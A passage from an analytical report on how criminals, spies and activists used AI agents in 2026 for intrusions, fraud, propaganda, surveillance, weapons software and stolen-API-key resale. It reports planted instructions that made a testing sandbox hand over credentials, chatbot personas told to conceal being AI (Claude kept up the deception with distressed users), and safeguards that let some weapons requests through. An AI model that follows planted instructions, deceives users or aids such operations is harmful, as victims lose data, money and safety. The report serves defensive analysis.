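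Walton is right that Sysdig's evidence doesn't show that the agent chose its victim. The remark about the Bitcoin address goes further than the evidence supports, since the wallet could be the operator's. Otherwise, the two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Clark uses "end-to-end" to describe the technical work, while Walton discusses who started it and who is responsible.

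Clark concludes that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. JadePuffer's attack supports this for destroying a database, but not for earning money from it. An extortionist has to understand that victims pay for a working key, and this one either didn't know that or didn't check. If the wallet belonged to a stranger, the attacker could not have gained anything, but the victim would still have lost the records. The operator seems to have kept going, since a second Sysdig article covers later ransomware from JadePuffer that was built to destroy AI models.

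### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

On 8 September 2026, Google reported that an attacker, probably after money, had stolen thousands of credentials. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The agents scanned for targets, harvested credentials and fixed their own technical problems without an operator. The campaign took less than six hours.

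The espionage group of 2025 had its agents stop at several points for human approval. In this case, people seem to have made their decisions beforehand by writing the playbooks. This approach suits a thief who wants many credentials of roughly equal value, because no single one is worth a person's attention. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". SiliconANGLE doesn't report what the thieves did with the credentials, so their profit is unknown.

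At that point, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. A group with suspected links to China had used Gemini to design one for the early stages of an intrusion, but had only tried to build it by the time Google shut down the accounts and other assets involved.

### Criminals, spies, students and an activist

The attackers in the four most informative intrusion cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report had very different motives. They all used Claude models less capable than the company's Fable and Mythos models, so the cases don't show what Anthropic's most capable systems could do for an attacker.

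The criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They worked separately, with their own tools, and Anthropic tracks them together as GTG-50014. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used it to extract data from about 200 of the supplier's customers. That affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which work much like passwords, from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

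Agents did nearly all the work in that last theft. The criminals typically gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it examine the victim's systems and keep trying until it succeeded. Anthropic believes that the criminals often didn't understand those systems. In one case, a single stolen token led to full control of a company's cloud systems within about three hours. People still made the extortion demands and ran the businesses that sold the stolen data. One affiliate's shop sold payment card records, with a map of the victims' addresses.

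The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 wanted information about Ukraine and military drones. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian hacking group. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The operators spent several days taking the kit apart and discovered the manufacturer's suppliers and an unannounced product. They also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach particular guests. In North Africa, they took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority.

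Agents researched the group's targets, ran much of its phishing, executed commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from cloud storage with nobody present. People chose each target, but otherwise they mainly adjusted the agents' instructions when a workflow needed improving.

The students were two computing undergraduates in GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking team probably based in Changsha. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security. By Anthropic's account they were only part of the team, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* at one point credits the operation to them. The team targeted about 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved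 names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The team's agents also looked for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and kept working while their owners were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month, but the team had run its own laboratory tests on only some of its findings. People developed the tools and read the results. They also took a direct part in some intrusions, but only against victims in China. Anthropic classes the operation as espionage because its targets and the material it collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. It does not identify a client, and young people building a reputation in the security industry might have had their own reasons.

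GTG-50029, a lone activist, took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data from at least 14 European political and media targets. The data included records of party donors and members, student applications, some from minors, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. Agents collected about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a political campaign platform. The agents handled the reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings, and the activist ran the whole operation for a month on stolen API keys.

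The worst harm came after the break-ins, when Claude helped the activist build the searchable public list of a political movement's supporters. This involved combining the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from data breaches carried out by others, including health identifiers and justice records.

### An attack with nobody in the loop

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out entirely on its own. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several agents that follows security fixes to widely used software, works out what weakness each fix reveals, and attacks without waiting for approval. Some of the attackers' scripts also removed other hackers' access to the compromised systems.

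Files on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google concluded from comments in the attackers' code that they speak Russian, but it did not name a group or a government. The number of victims and the attackers' motive remain unclear. The agents acted quickly rather than stealthily and left conspicuous traces, which should help investigators.

Google had seen no such system in use ten weeks earlier. Sysdig had made a similar claim about JadePuffer in July, and Anthropic had called the 2025 espionage campaign the first large attack to run mostly without human intervention. The three companies applied different standards. The 2025 campaign paused for human approval, and nobody knows who supplied JadePuffer's target and password. Google's claim covers finding the flaw as well as using it. A person still had to build and start the system Google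 described before it could run on its own, and one of its files included instructions on where to enter API keys.

Google expects other attackers to adopt such systems because they are easy to start using and to extend. Otto reports that it had already seen people use freely available attack frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

### Familiar weaknesses and more victims

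Anthropic found that none of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, exposed services, equipment that lacked security updates, and phishing. JadePuffer relied on a flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. Individual flaws can still be new even when the kind of weakness is familiar. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites, and the students' agents searched for new ones around the clock. Basic precautions would have stopped much of what these operators did, but they offer less protection against a flaw that nobody has announced or one whose fix was released the same day.

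Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Google counted 22 in use in August 2026. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. The increase is consistent with agents finding more of them, but the count includes attacks made without AI and doesn't show the cause. AI also produces many attacks that don't work. After the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them.

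One person can now attack many organisations, as the activist and the man who broke into 14 companies did. Some of the larger totals are due as much to the choice of victim as to AI. The affiliate who reached 200 companies broke into one supplier that served them all, and suppliers were attractive targets before agents existed. An agent still helps after the break-in, when someone has to search 200 customers' data for anything worth taking. Previously, a small gang would have had to ignore most of the data or find more people.

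### Why people still make some decisions

The people in Anthropic's cases had good reasons to choose the targets, control the money and review the results themselves. Agents can invent passwords, so their results need checking. A spy also knows which ministry matters this month, and an extortionist may know which companies tend to pay. An agent can't learn either of these things from the victim's computers.

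Supervising an agent takes little time when there are few targets. Spending ten minutes on approvals for each of 30 organisations takes five hours, which a state service can easily spare, and it protects the service from wasting access it may never regain. For 10,000 targets, the same ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, or more than 40 working weeks. Criminals who attack in bulk therefore have the strongest reason to remove the human, while spies with a short list have little. The thief who took thousands of credentials and the Russian spies who decided on each target fit this pattern reasonably well.

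Human control of targets and money is also incomplete. In the 2025 extortion case, the agent worked out how much to demand. The students' agents added newly found systems to the list for the next search, so the list grew partly without human input. In Google's November case, it isn't clear who or what picked the French websites. People have kept these decisions mostly because doing so benefits them, and that could change as agents become more reliable.

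Giving an agent more freedom makes attacks cheaper and more numerous, but not necessarily more harmful. An attack's severity depends on what the attacker gains access to, what they do with it, and whether the victim can recover. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases. People in the Russian group chose each target, and the group obtained military technology that could matter in a war. By contrast, the students had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule, unsupervised, and much of what the agents gathered was already public.

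JadePuffer's agent was far more autonomous than the Russian group's, but it is known to have harmed only one victim. The damage was permanent partly because the agent discarded the encryption key, which didn't benefit the attacker. A competent human extortionist would have kept the key, and the victim could at least have tried to pay for the records' return.

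## Agents used for fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons software

Intruders mostly need technical labour, while fraudsters and propagandists depend more on people who can chat with strangers, translate and write. Security services and weapons makers need analysts and programmers. Language models now do part of each of these jobs. In many documented cases, the model only wrote text or code that a person or an ordinary program then used, and did not act as an agent.

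### Dating apps full of invented people

An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human. According to Anthropic, which tracks the studio as GTG-15001, Claude powered about three-quarters of the profiles users saw. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas chatted with at least 25,000 people.

Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, or almost 170,000 a day. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours would write 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to keep up. Chatting and matching used up a quota, which users could refill with coins bought in the app. The studio therefore made money from long conversations and, unlike most romance scammers, didn't have to persuade anyone to make a large transfer.

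The studio still hired people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do. Their presence helped convince users that everyone else was real too. These workers wrote little themselves, because a smaller model suggested three replies at a time and they tapped one.

The personas had instructions never to admit they were automated. They chatted without human approval, but Anthropic doesn't report that they handled payments or used other tools, which makes them closer to chatbots than to full agents. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the charges or the deception. In a few exchanges, users told a persona about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

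The studio's earnings are unknown. It depended on Apple's and Google's app stores, so it designed its apps to hide their real behaviour from the stores' reviewers. A ban from both stores would have cut it off from most potential customers, however cheaply it could produce messages.

### A fake romance and a fake rescue

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three stages: making contact, provoking a strong emotion and extracting money. Both scam networks it covers probably operated from Cambodia.

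The network that OpenAI calls Date Bait targeted young Indonesian men with social media advertisements for an invented dating agency. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT continued the conversation, with some automated help. A "mentor" then pressed each man to pay for a series of "tasks", such as a hotel deposit, at rising prices. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and blocked the victim once he had paid all he could. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200.)

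The chatbot did some of the receptionists' work. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports that listed how much the scammers hoped to get from each victim. But the network still had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, and people took part in the conversations that brought in money.

The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements did much to attract victims. A chatbot makes it cheaper to answer the men who respond, but the scammers still have to pay for the advertisements.

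The other network, False Witness, used no agent. Its staff mostly had ChatGPT translate messages and write replies in the style of a lawyer. They posed as at least six law firms that offered to recover money lost in earlier frauds. They also ran a fake website for the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI unit that collects reports of online crime. The "lawyers" promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then asked for deposits or a 15% fee in advance. They also used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards, as well as confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

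Recovery scams like this one are a large business with or without AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about them in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. The average is over $130,000 per complaint, so the total may include money that victims lost in the original fraud.

### Losses from all fraud and from fraud involving AI

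The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion, including $17.7 billion from fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
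| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to redirect payments) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The true share could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. When an FBI programme contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% did not know they were being scammed. The FBI also treats the gap between the two investment figures as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. This evidence is weak, because the gap would also appear if most investment scammers used little AI.

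A complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that AI caused the loss. For example, a faked video of a celebrity may attract a victim whom human scammers then persuade to pay. The FBI doesn't count cases involving agents separately.

The figures don't clearly show that AI makes each fraud more lucrative. Complaints that mentioned AI reported average losses of about $40,000, almost twice the overall average, partly because a larger share of them concerned investments, where losses are large. The average loss from investment fraud was about $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. For romance fraud, the average was lower in complaints that mentioned AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

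The FBI's data cannot show a trend because the agency did not record AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024. In Britain, scams involving AI rose by almost 400% in a year, according to Financial Conduct Authority figures in Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). Some of that increase may come from victims becoming more alert to AI. The much larger totals in the news usually cover all fraud. For example, Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scams and estimates of more than $500 billion a year, neither of which isolates AI.

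Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of it to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. A group that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by replacing them with a model than the dating-app studio did. It may gain more from using the model to communicate in languages its captives don't speak.

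Fraudsters can still have difficulty collecting the money. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to stop $1.16 billion in suspected fraudulent transfers and froze 58% of it. However, the $1.16 billion equalled only about 6% of reported losses, and more than half of all losses involved cryptocurrency, which banks can't recall.

### Cheap articles and scarce readers

Propagandists need an audience more than they need payments. Investigators often use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation got. The table shows the lowest four categories, with cases that Anthropic and OpenAI rated. The top two require still broader public attention or an effect on policy.

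| Category | How far the content spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Tweets in Kenya, written in batches of 50 to look like spontaneous opinion |
| 2 | Several platforms, but no real audience beyond the operation's own accounts | About 70 fake news sites run from France |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts and comments from a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network |
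| 4 | Mainstream media | Scripts for a radio station in the Central African Republic |

The scale measures how far content travels, which is weak evidence of whether anyone believes it. An operation can reach even Category 4 with few readers. OpenAI placed a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina at the low end of that category. Regional news sites had published some of the campaign's articles, but its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

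Anthropic traced the French sites, which it tracks as GTG-54002, to the digital advertising agency LKM Company. The sites posed as local newsrooms on six continents and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. An automated system requested each article in a fixed format and published it. Claude supplied only the text, replacing the writers and translators that 70 newsrooms would otherwise need.

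The agency changed its political positions to suit its customers. Anthropic could not identify them, but 318 articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and typically took its government's side, so at least one customer may have had a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda. Most of the articles Anthropic found got little visible attention, even though more than 250 fake accounts promoted them on X. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience, so the sites might have done better with more time.

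The radio operation, GTG-04001, had an audience from the start because it supplied an existing station. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created in 2017. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. The operator supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also did office work, such as drafting contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and recommending which employees to dismiss. It refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke action against them.

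In this case, the Russian state was behind the work, and Claude did tasks that would otherwise have required writers and administrators. The station would probably have reached the same listeners with scripts written by people. Anthropic doesn't report how many people listened or whether the broadcasts changed anyone's mind.

In the Rybar case, OpenAI found that one prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed too, but a 2,600-fold difference between tweets from the same prompt is much easier to explain by the accounts than by the writing.

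A large staff doesn't guarantee an audience for propaganda either. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described propaganda and harassment operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found matching videos with no more than four views each, and a cartoon with 108. According to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

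### Why clients pay anyway

A propaganda company can make money without reaching real people if its clients can't easily check the results. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake X accounts. Users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, a figure Anthropic could not verify. High view counts may be enough to keep a client paying, and AI makes them cheaper to produce.

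Campaigns that might reach more people cost more. In the Rybar case, one user asked ChatGPT to edit and translate sales proposals for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious budgeted at up to $600,000 a year. The plans included running social media accounts, recruiting local agents and organising large events. OpenAI found no sign that any of the work on the ground took place.

### Conversations with one person at a time

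Conversational bots might help influence campaigns overcome their shortage of readers by approaching people individually. In September 2026, Google said it had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the gains Google saw were in translation, writing content and inventing personas.

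An operation that Anthropic disclosed the same month came close. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's posts to copy his style. The agent then imitated him on Telegram, holding live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. It kept instructions in long-term memory and could continue producing content without a person directing each session, though a committee reviewed some of the work.

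Anthropic placed the operation in Category 2 and doesn't report that the conversations persuaded or recruited anyone. Google's statement was about successful use, so it may still be right. The scale also doesn't capture some of the potential harm. The operation compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories, and these profiles could endanger them even if they ignored every message.

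### A surveillance platform for Mali

A consultant probably based in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of this information, but the consultant had the platform designed to work without one.

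Claude did the work of a software team in writing the code, but it didn't monitor anyone itself. A different model, running on the service's own computers, produces the dossiers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but could not stop the platform's deployment.

A state can run such a system without making a profit, but it needs access to the phone networks and officers to act on what they learn. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security forces detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists. Anthropic doesn't connect any particular arrest to the platform.

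A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups has replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Claude translated and summarised sources and drafted dossiers for this work. The operator chose the subjects, who ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

### Weapons software

A cell in northern Yemen, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-87001, wanted guidance software for a rocket and for longer-range missiles, including one meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write and test code, while people set the goals, supplied the hardware and fired the rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through.

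The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, since its members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they have put a working weapon into use, and does not say who paid for the programme. Before the ban, they built simulation tools that run without Claude, so they can probably continue some of the software work. They also need parts and test firings, which an agent can't supply.

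Anthropic describes five other weapons-related cases, three in China and two in Russia. In one, a small team of probable freelancers in Russia used Claude Code to develop software for a group of attack drones. They designed it to let the drones select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that any drone flew with it. The team claimed to have Russian government funding, but Anthropic could not verify this.

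According to Anthropic, the people who used Claude to develop weapons already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware. They used Claude in place of programmers, so these cases are poor evidence that it could help a novice build a weapon.

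## The trade in stolen AI access

The activist who attacked European political parties ran agents on stolen API keys at their owners' expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. According to Sysdig, researchers published the first documented cases in mid-2024.

Someone who steals AI credentials can sell them or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense. Anthropic points out that the credentials also help hide who is behind an attack.

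### Why agents make access worth more

An agent that works for hours costs far more to run than a chatbot conversation, because it calls the model again at every step and usually sends back the record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds one page to that record, a task of 100 steps makes the model read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pages, compared with one page for a single question. Developers often charge less for text the model has already read, which narrows the gap in cost but still leaves it large.

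Thieves can run up charges on stolen accounts faster than any person typing questions could. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in one of these break-ins, the thieves' software called models more than 500,000 times in under eight hours, which is over 17 calls a second.

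Someone who stole an API key from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used $600,000 of credits in March 2026. That amount would pay for a model to check about 490,000 smart contracts for flaws, at the $1.22 that Xiao and colleagues paid to check one.

Discounted access lowers the break-even value further. If model access is the only cost of an attempt, a 90% discount would reduce the hypothetical agent's break-even value from $500 per success to $50. A thief who uses a stolen key instead of selling it gives up the money from the sale, so even that access has a cost, though one well below the official price.

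### From a leaked key to a paying customer

Many API keys leak because their owners leave them in public code, mobile apps or websites. Malware steals others by copying saved logins from people's computers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a collection of such data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It included dozens of working API keys and thousands of session tokens, which keep a user logged in without a password.

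Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* counts the tokens by company. Anthropic logins turned up on 404 machines, about 7% of the total, and 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens had not yet expired. Google had 9,213 tokens that were still valid, but a Google login also opens email and other services, so that figure is weak evidence of demand for AI. The count doesn't separate paid accounts from free ones.

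Thieves can collect many keys at once by breaking into companies that hold them for customers. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) report that at least nine such platforms disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and they had added three more to their count by 3 November. They attribute LLMjacking "at scale" to a series of attacks by agents on these platforms. Agents therefore help steal the access that other agents use. CyberInsider reports that Google found a criminal system that could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services.

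People who steal access often leave the selling to others. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in December 2025 and January 2026 in which three connected actors found exposed AI systems, tested them and sold access. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google was describing a "division of labor" between thieves and resellers it calls "LLM Mixers".

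A mixer pools many stolen keys behind one service and replaces them as they stop working. This makes subscriptions easier to sell, since few customers would pay for one that relied on a single key and might end the same afternoon.

Some resellers exploit free credits instead of stealing from other customers. Poison Claude offers cheap access to Claude models by collecting the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud service gives new accounts. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Cloud companies offer start-ups much larger credits, up to $350,000 from Google, and another reseller claims to use start-up credits for its access.

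The customers are a mixed group. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. But resellers' websites can look professional, and Kirk thinks some buyers may not realise they are breaking the developer's rules. He also thinks it highly probable that people in China use such services to reach American models they can't use directly. So the size of the market is a poor guide to how many attacks it supports.

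### Prices

Average marketplace prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to Mitchell, citing Google's September threat report. Demand rose sharply for Gemini and Claude accounts and for accounts with the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. Mitchell gives no dollar prices, so the increase doesn't show how much an attacker has to spend.

Reported discounts vary widely. Techzine gives 40% to 60% below the official price for the campaign at the start of the year, while Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90%. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* interview with Google's John Hultquist, gives a maximum of 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6.

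If stolen access starts at 95% below the official price, its price can double and still be 90% below. Prices may have risen because more people want to run agents, because newer models are more useful, or because developers have closed more stolen accounts. Only the last would be a success for enforcement, and the average price doesn't show which one caused the rise.

One reseller charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and shifted almost $1 million in costs to a single company. It would have needed to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so it probably earned much less than the company lost. Thieves commonly gain less than their victims lose, so even a small resale business can do a lot of harm.

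### A reseller that robbed its customers

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude. According to Anthropic, the access was not cheap, and the service secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also installed a program on customers' computers that stole their Anthropic credentials, and the group sold these to other resellers.

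The group could therefore earn from the same person twice, through the subscription and through the stolen account. A customer who already paid for Claude and wanted more of it cheaply could have their own account end up with another reseller. Anthropic doesn't report how many people bought the service or what the group earned.

This kind of fraud is hard for customers to discover because they see only the answers, and many models write plausible ones. Someone who knowingly bought illicit access also has little reason to complain to Anthropic or the police. In a similar scheme, changing a password or key did not end the theft, because malware still on the victim's computer collected the new one.

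Even resellers that provide the advertised model are risky. *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Poison Claude's operator can see every customer's prompts. An employee could expose their company's private code, and an attacker could reveal a planned victim to another criminal. These risks reduce what illicit access is worth and may deter careful attackers more than the official price does.

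### Thirty AI companies in four days

GTG-50020, a financially motivated, Russian-speaking group, attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms before using the same methods against the AI industry.

Its first success there was against a company with an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for testing AI. The group planted malicious instructions that caused the sandbox to release the credentials it held, including the company's working keys for several AI providers.

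The group's system then automatically switched from its own keys to the victim's. It used the stolen keys to continue attacking the company and unrelated targets, so the victim was paying for attacks on itself. The ShinyHunters affiliates similarly used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain.

GTG-50020 then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It reused one approach that had worked, with small changes for each company. People set the scope for each target, while agents tested for flaws and exploited them unsupervised. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the companies lost keys.

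The group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that the group took keys only from customers' systems and never got into Anthropic's own. The company has an interest in reporting this, and no outside account confirms it. The attempt makes economic sense because an unreleased model might offer abilities that rivals and most defenders don't have, while a stolen key to a public model gives a thief only what any customer can buy.

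### An agent designed to run on hijacked models

Symantec's researchers found a more automated version of the same idea with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In summer 2026, the honeypot captured the full instructions for an attack agent. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the operators designed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using hijacked models to plan them.

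The agent had about 74 tools, including ones for finding targets, stealing databases and credentials, and managing infected machines. A separate request to the honeypot contained a program for mining cryptocurrency. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the agent as taking over exposed models and using them both to steal credentials and to mine cryptocurrency. Some of the stolen credentials could give the operation access to more models.

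The honeypot did not execute the agent's tools, so the captured traffic shows what the operators intended but not whether they succeeded. The limit of 100,000 actions is a setting, and nobody has reported a run of that length. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that total covers all outside traffic, not just this agent's.

Such an agent can harm both the owner of the hijacked model it uses for planning and the party it then attacks. The owner may lose only some processing time and so have little reason to investigate, even if the other victim loses a database.

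### Why bans and bills deter less

An attacker who loses an account normally needs time and money to set up another, but 龙 reports that some sellers of stolen access promise free replacements if a developer bans the account. This works like insurance included in the price. Revoking a stolen key also interrupts its owner's business, so a developer has to be more careful with it than with an account that a criminal opened.

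Attackers who pay by usage usually have to consider whether another attempt is worth the money, but a flat fee of $60 lets them make more attempts at no extra charge. They are then limited only by the quotas on the stolen accounts and how long it takes someone to notice. Hultquist sees a wider imbalance, because attackers pay a fraction of what defenders pay for computing. At a 90% discount, an attacker can run ten scans for what the software's owner pays for one.

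Kirk warns that attacks are far harder for investigators to trace to their source when they run on stolen accounts. But Anthropic still detected the activist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50020, all of whom used other people's keys. A developer can recognise an attack from the requests and stop it, but may not learn whom to ban permanently.

That option is unavailable when attackers run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a victim's servers. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, does this to avoid the monitoring on commercial services. The model's developer has no account to close and sees none of the requests. Only the server's owner can notice the misuse, and Hultquist warns that a company that has just installed AI equipment may not find a sudden rise in computing use suspicious.

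### Who pays

The owner of a stolen key normally gets the bill. One software architect found a charge of $25,000 in April 2026, and some organisations in Google's investigations ran up charges of $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. Several victims had never used the AI services they were billed for. Intruders had broken into their cloud accounts and turned on the services, so even a company that uses no AI can receive a large bill for it.

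*Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that thieves used a stolen METR API key for three weeks. METR wasn't paying for the credits, according to *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026), so the cost presumably fell on whoever had supplied them. Not expecting a bill may help explain why nobody noticed for weeks, since METR had less reason to watch for one.

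Providers bear the cost when resellers exploit free credits or when providers waive a victim's charges. But if the victim pays in full, the provider earns money from the theft. The provider still has reasons to prevent theft, such as keeping customers and freeing scarce computing capacity, but its immediate financial interest is weaker than the victim's.

### What owners and providers can do

Spending caps are the most direct way to limit the loss. METR lost about $29,000 a day on average, so a daily cap of $1,000 would have kept the total to $21,000 over three weeks. But an organisation that runs large tests may need to spend more than that itself, and a thief who uses up the allowance leaves the owner unable to work. Google also recommends quotas for each model, keys that work only with the models their owner needs, and checks for secrets in public code. It advises companies to treat any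 AI service they did not switch on as a critical security incident.

A second proof of identity at login protects against stolen passwords, but a thief with a valid session token can skip the login. Kirk therefore recommends watching for sessions that suddenly change location or device, and accepting API keys only from known network addresses. Okta, where he works, sells tools for monitoring sessions, but restricting keys doesn't require them. Restricting keys by address would stop most resale, because the buyers of stolen access connect from elsewhere. It does less against an intruder who runs agents from inside the victim's own cloud account.

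Providers can make free credits harder to collect. An AI video company that offered free trials received over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 network addresses. Okta has not yet seen passkeys, logins tied to a user's device, in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. Requiring passkeys would probably slow resellers down, but it would also add a step for the honest customers the free trial is meant to attract.

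## Agents hijacked while working for someone else

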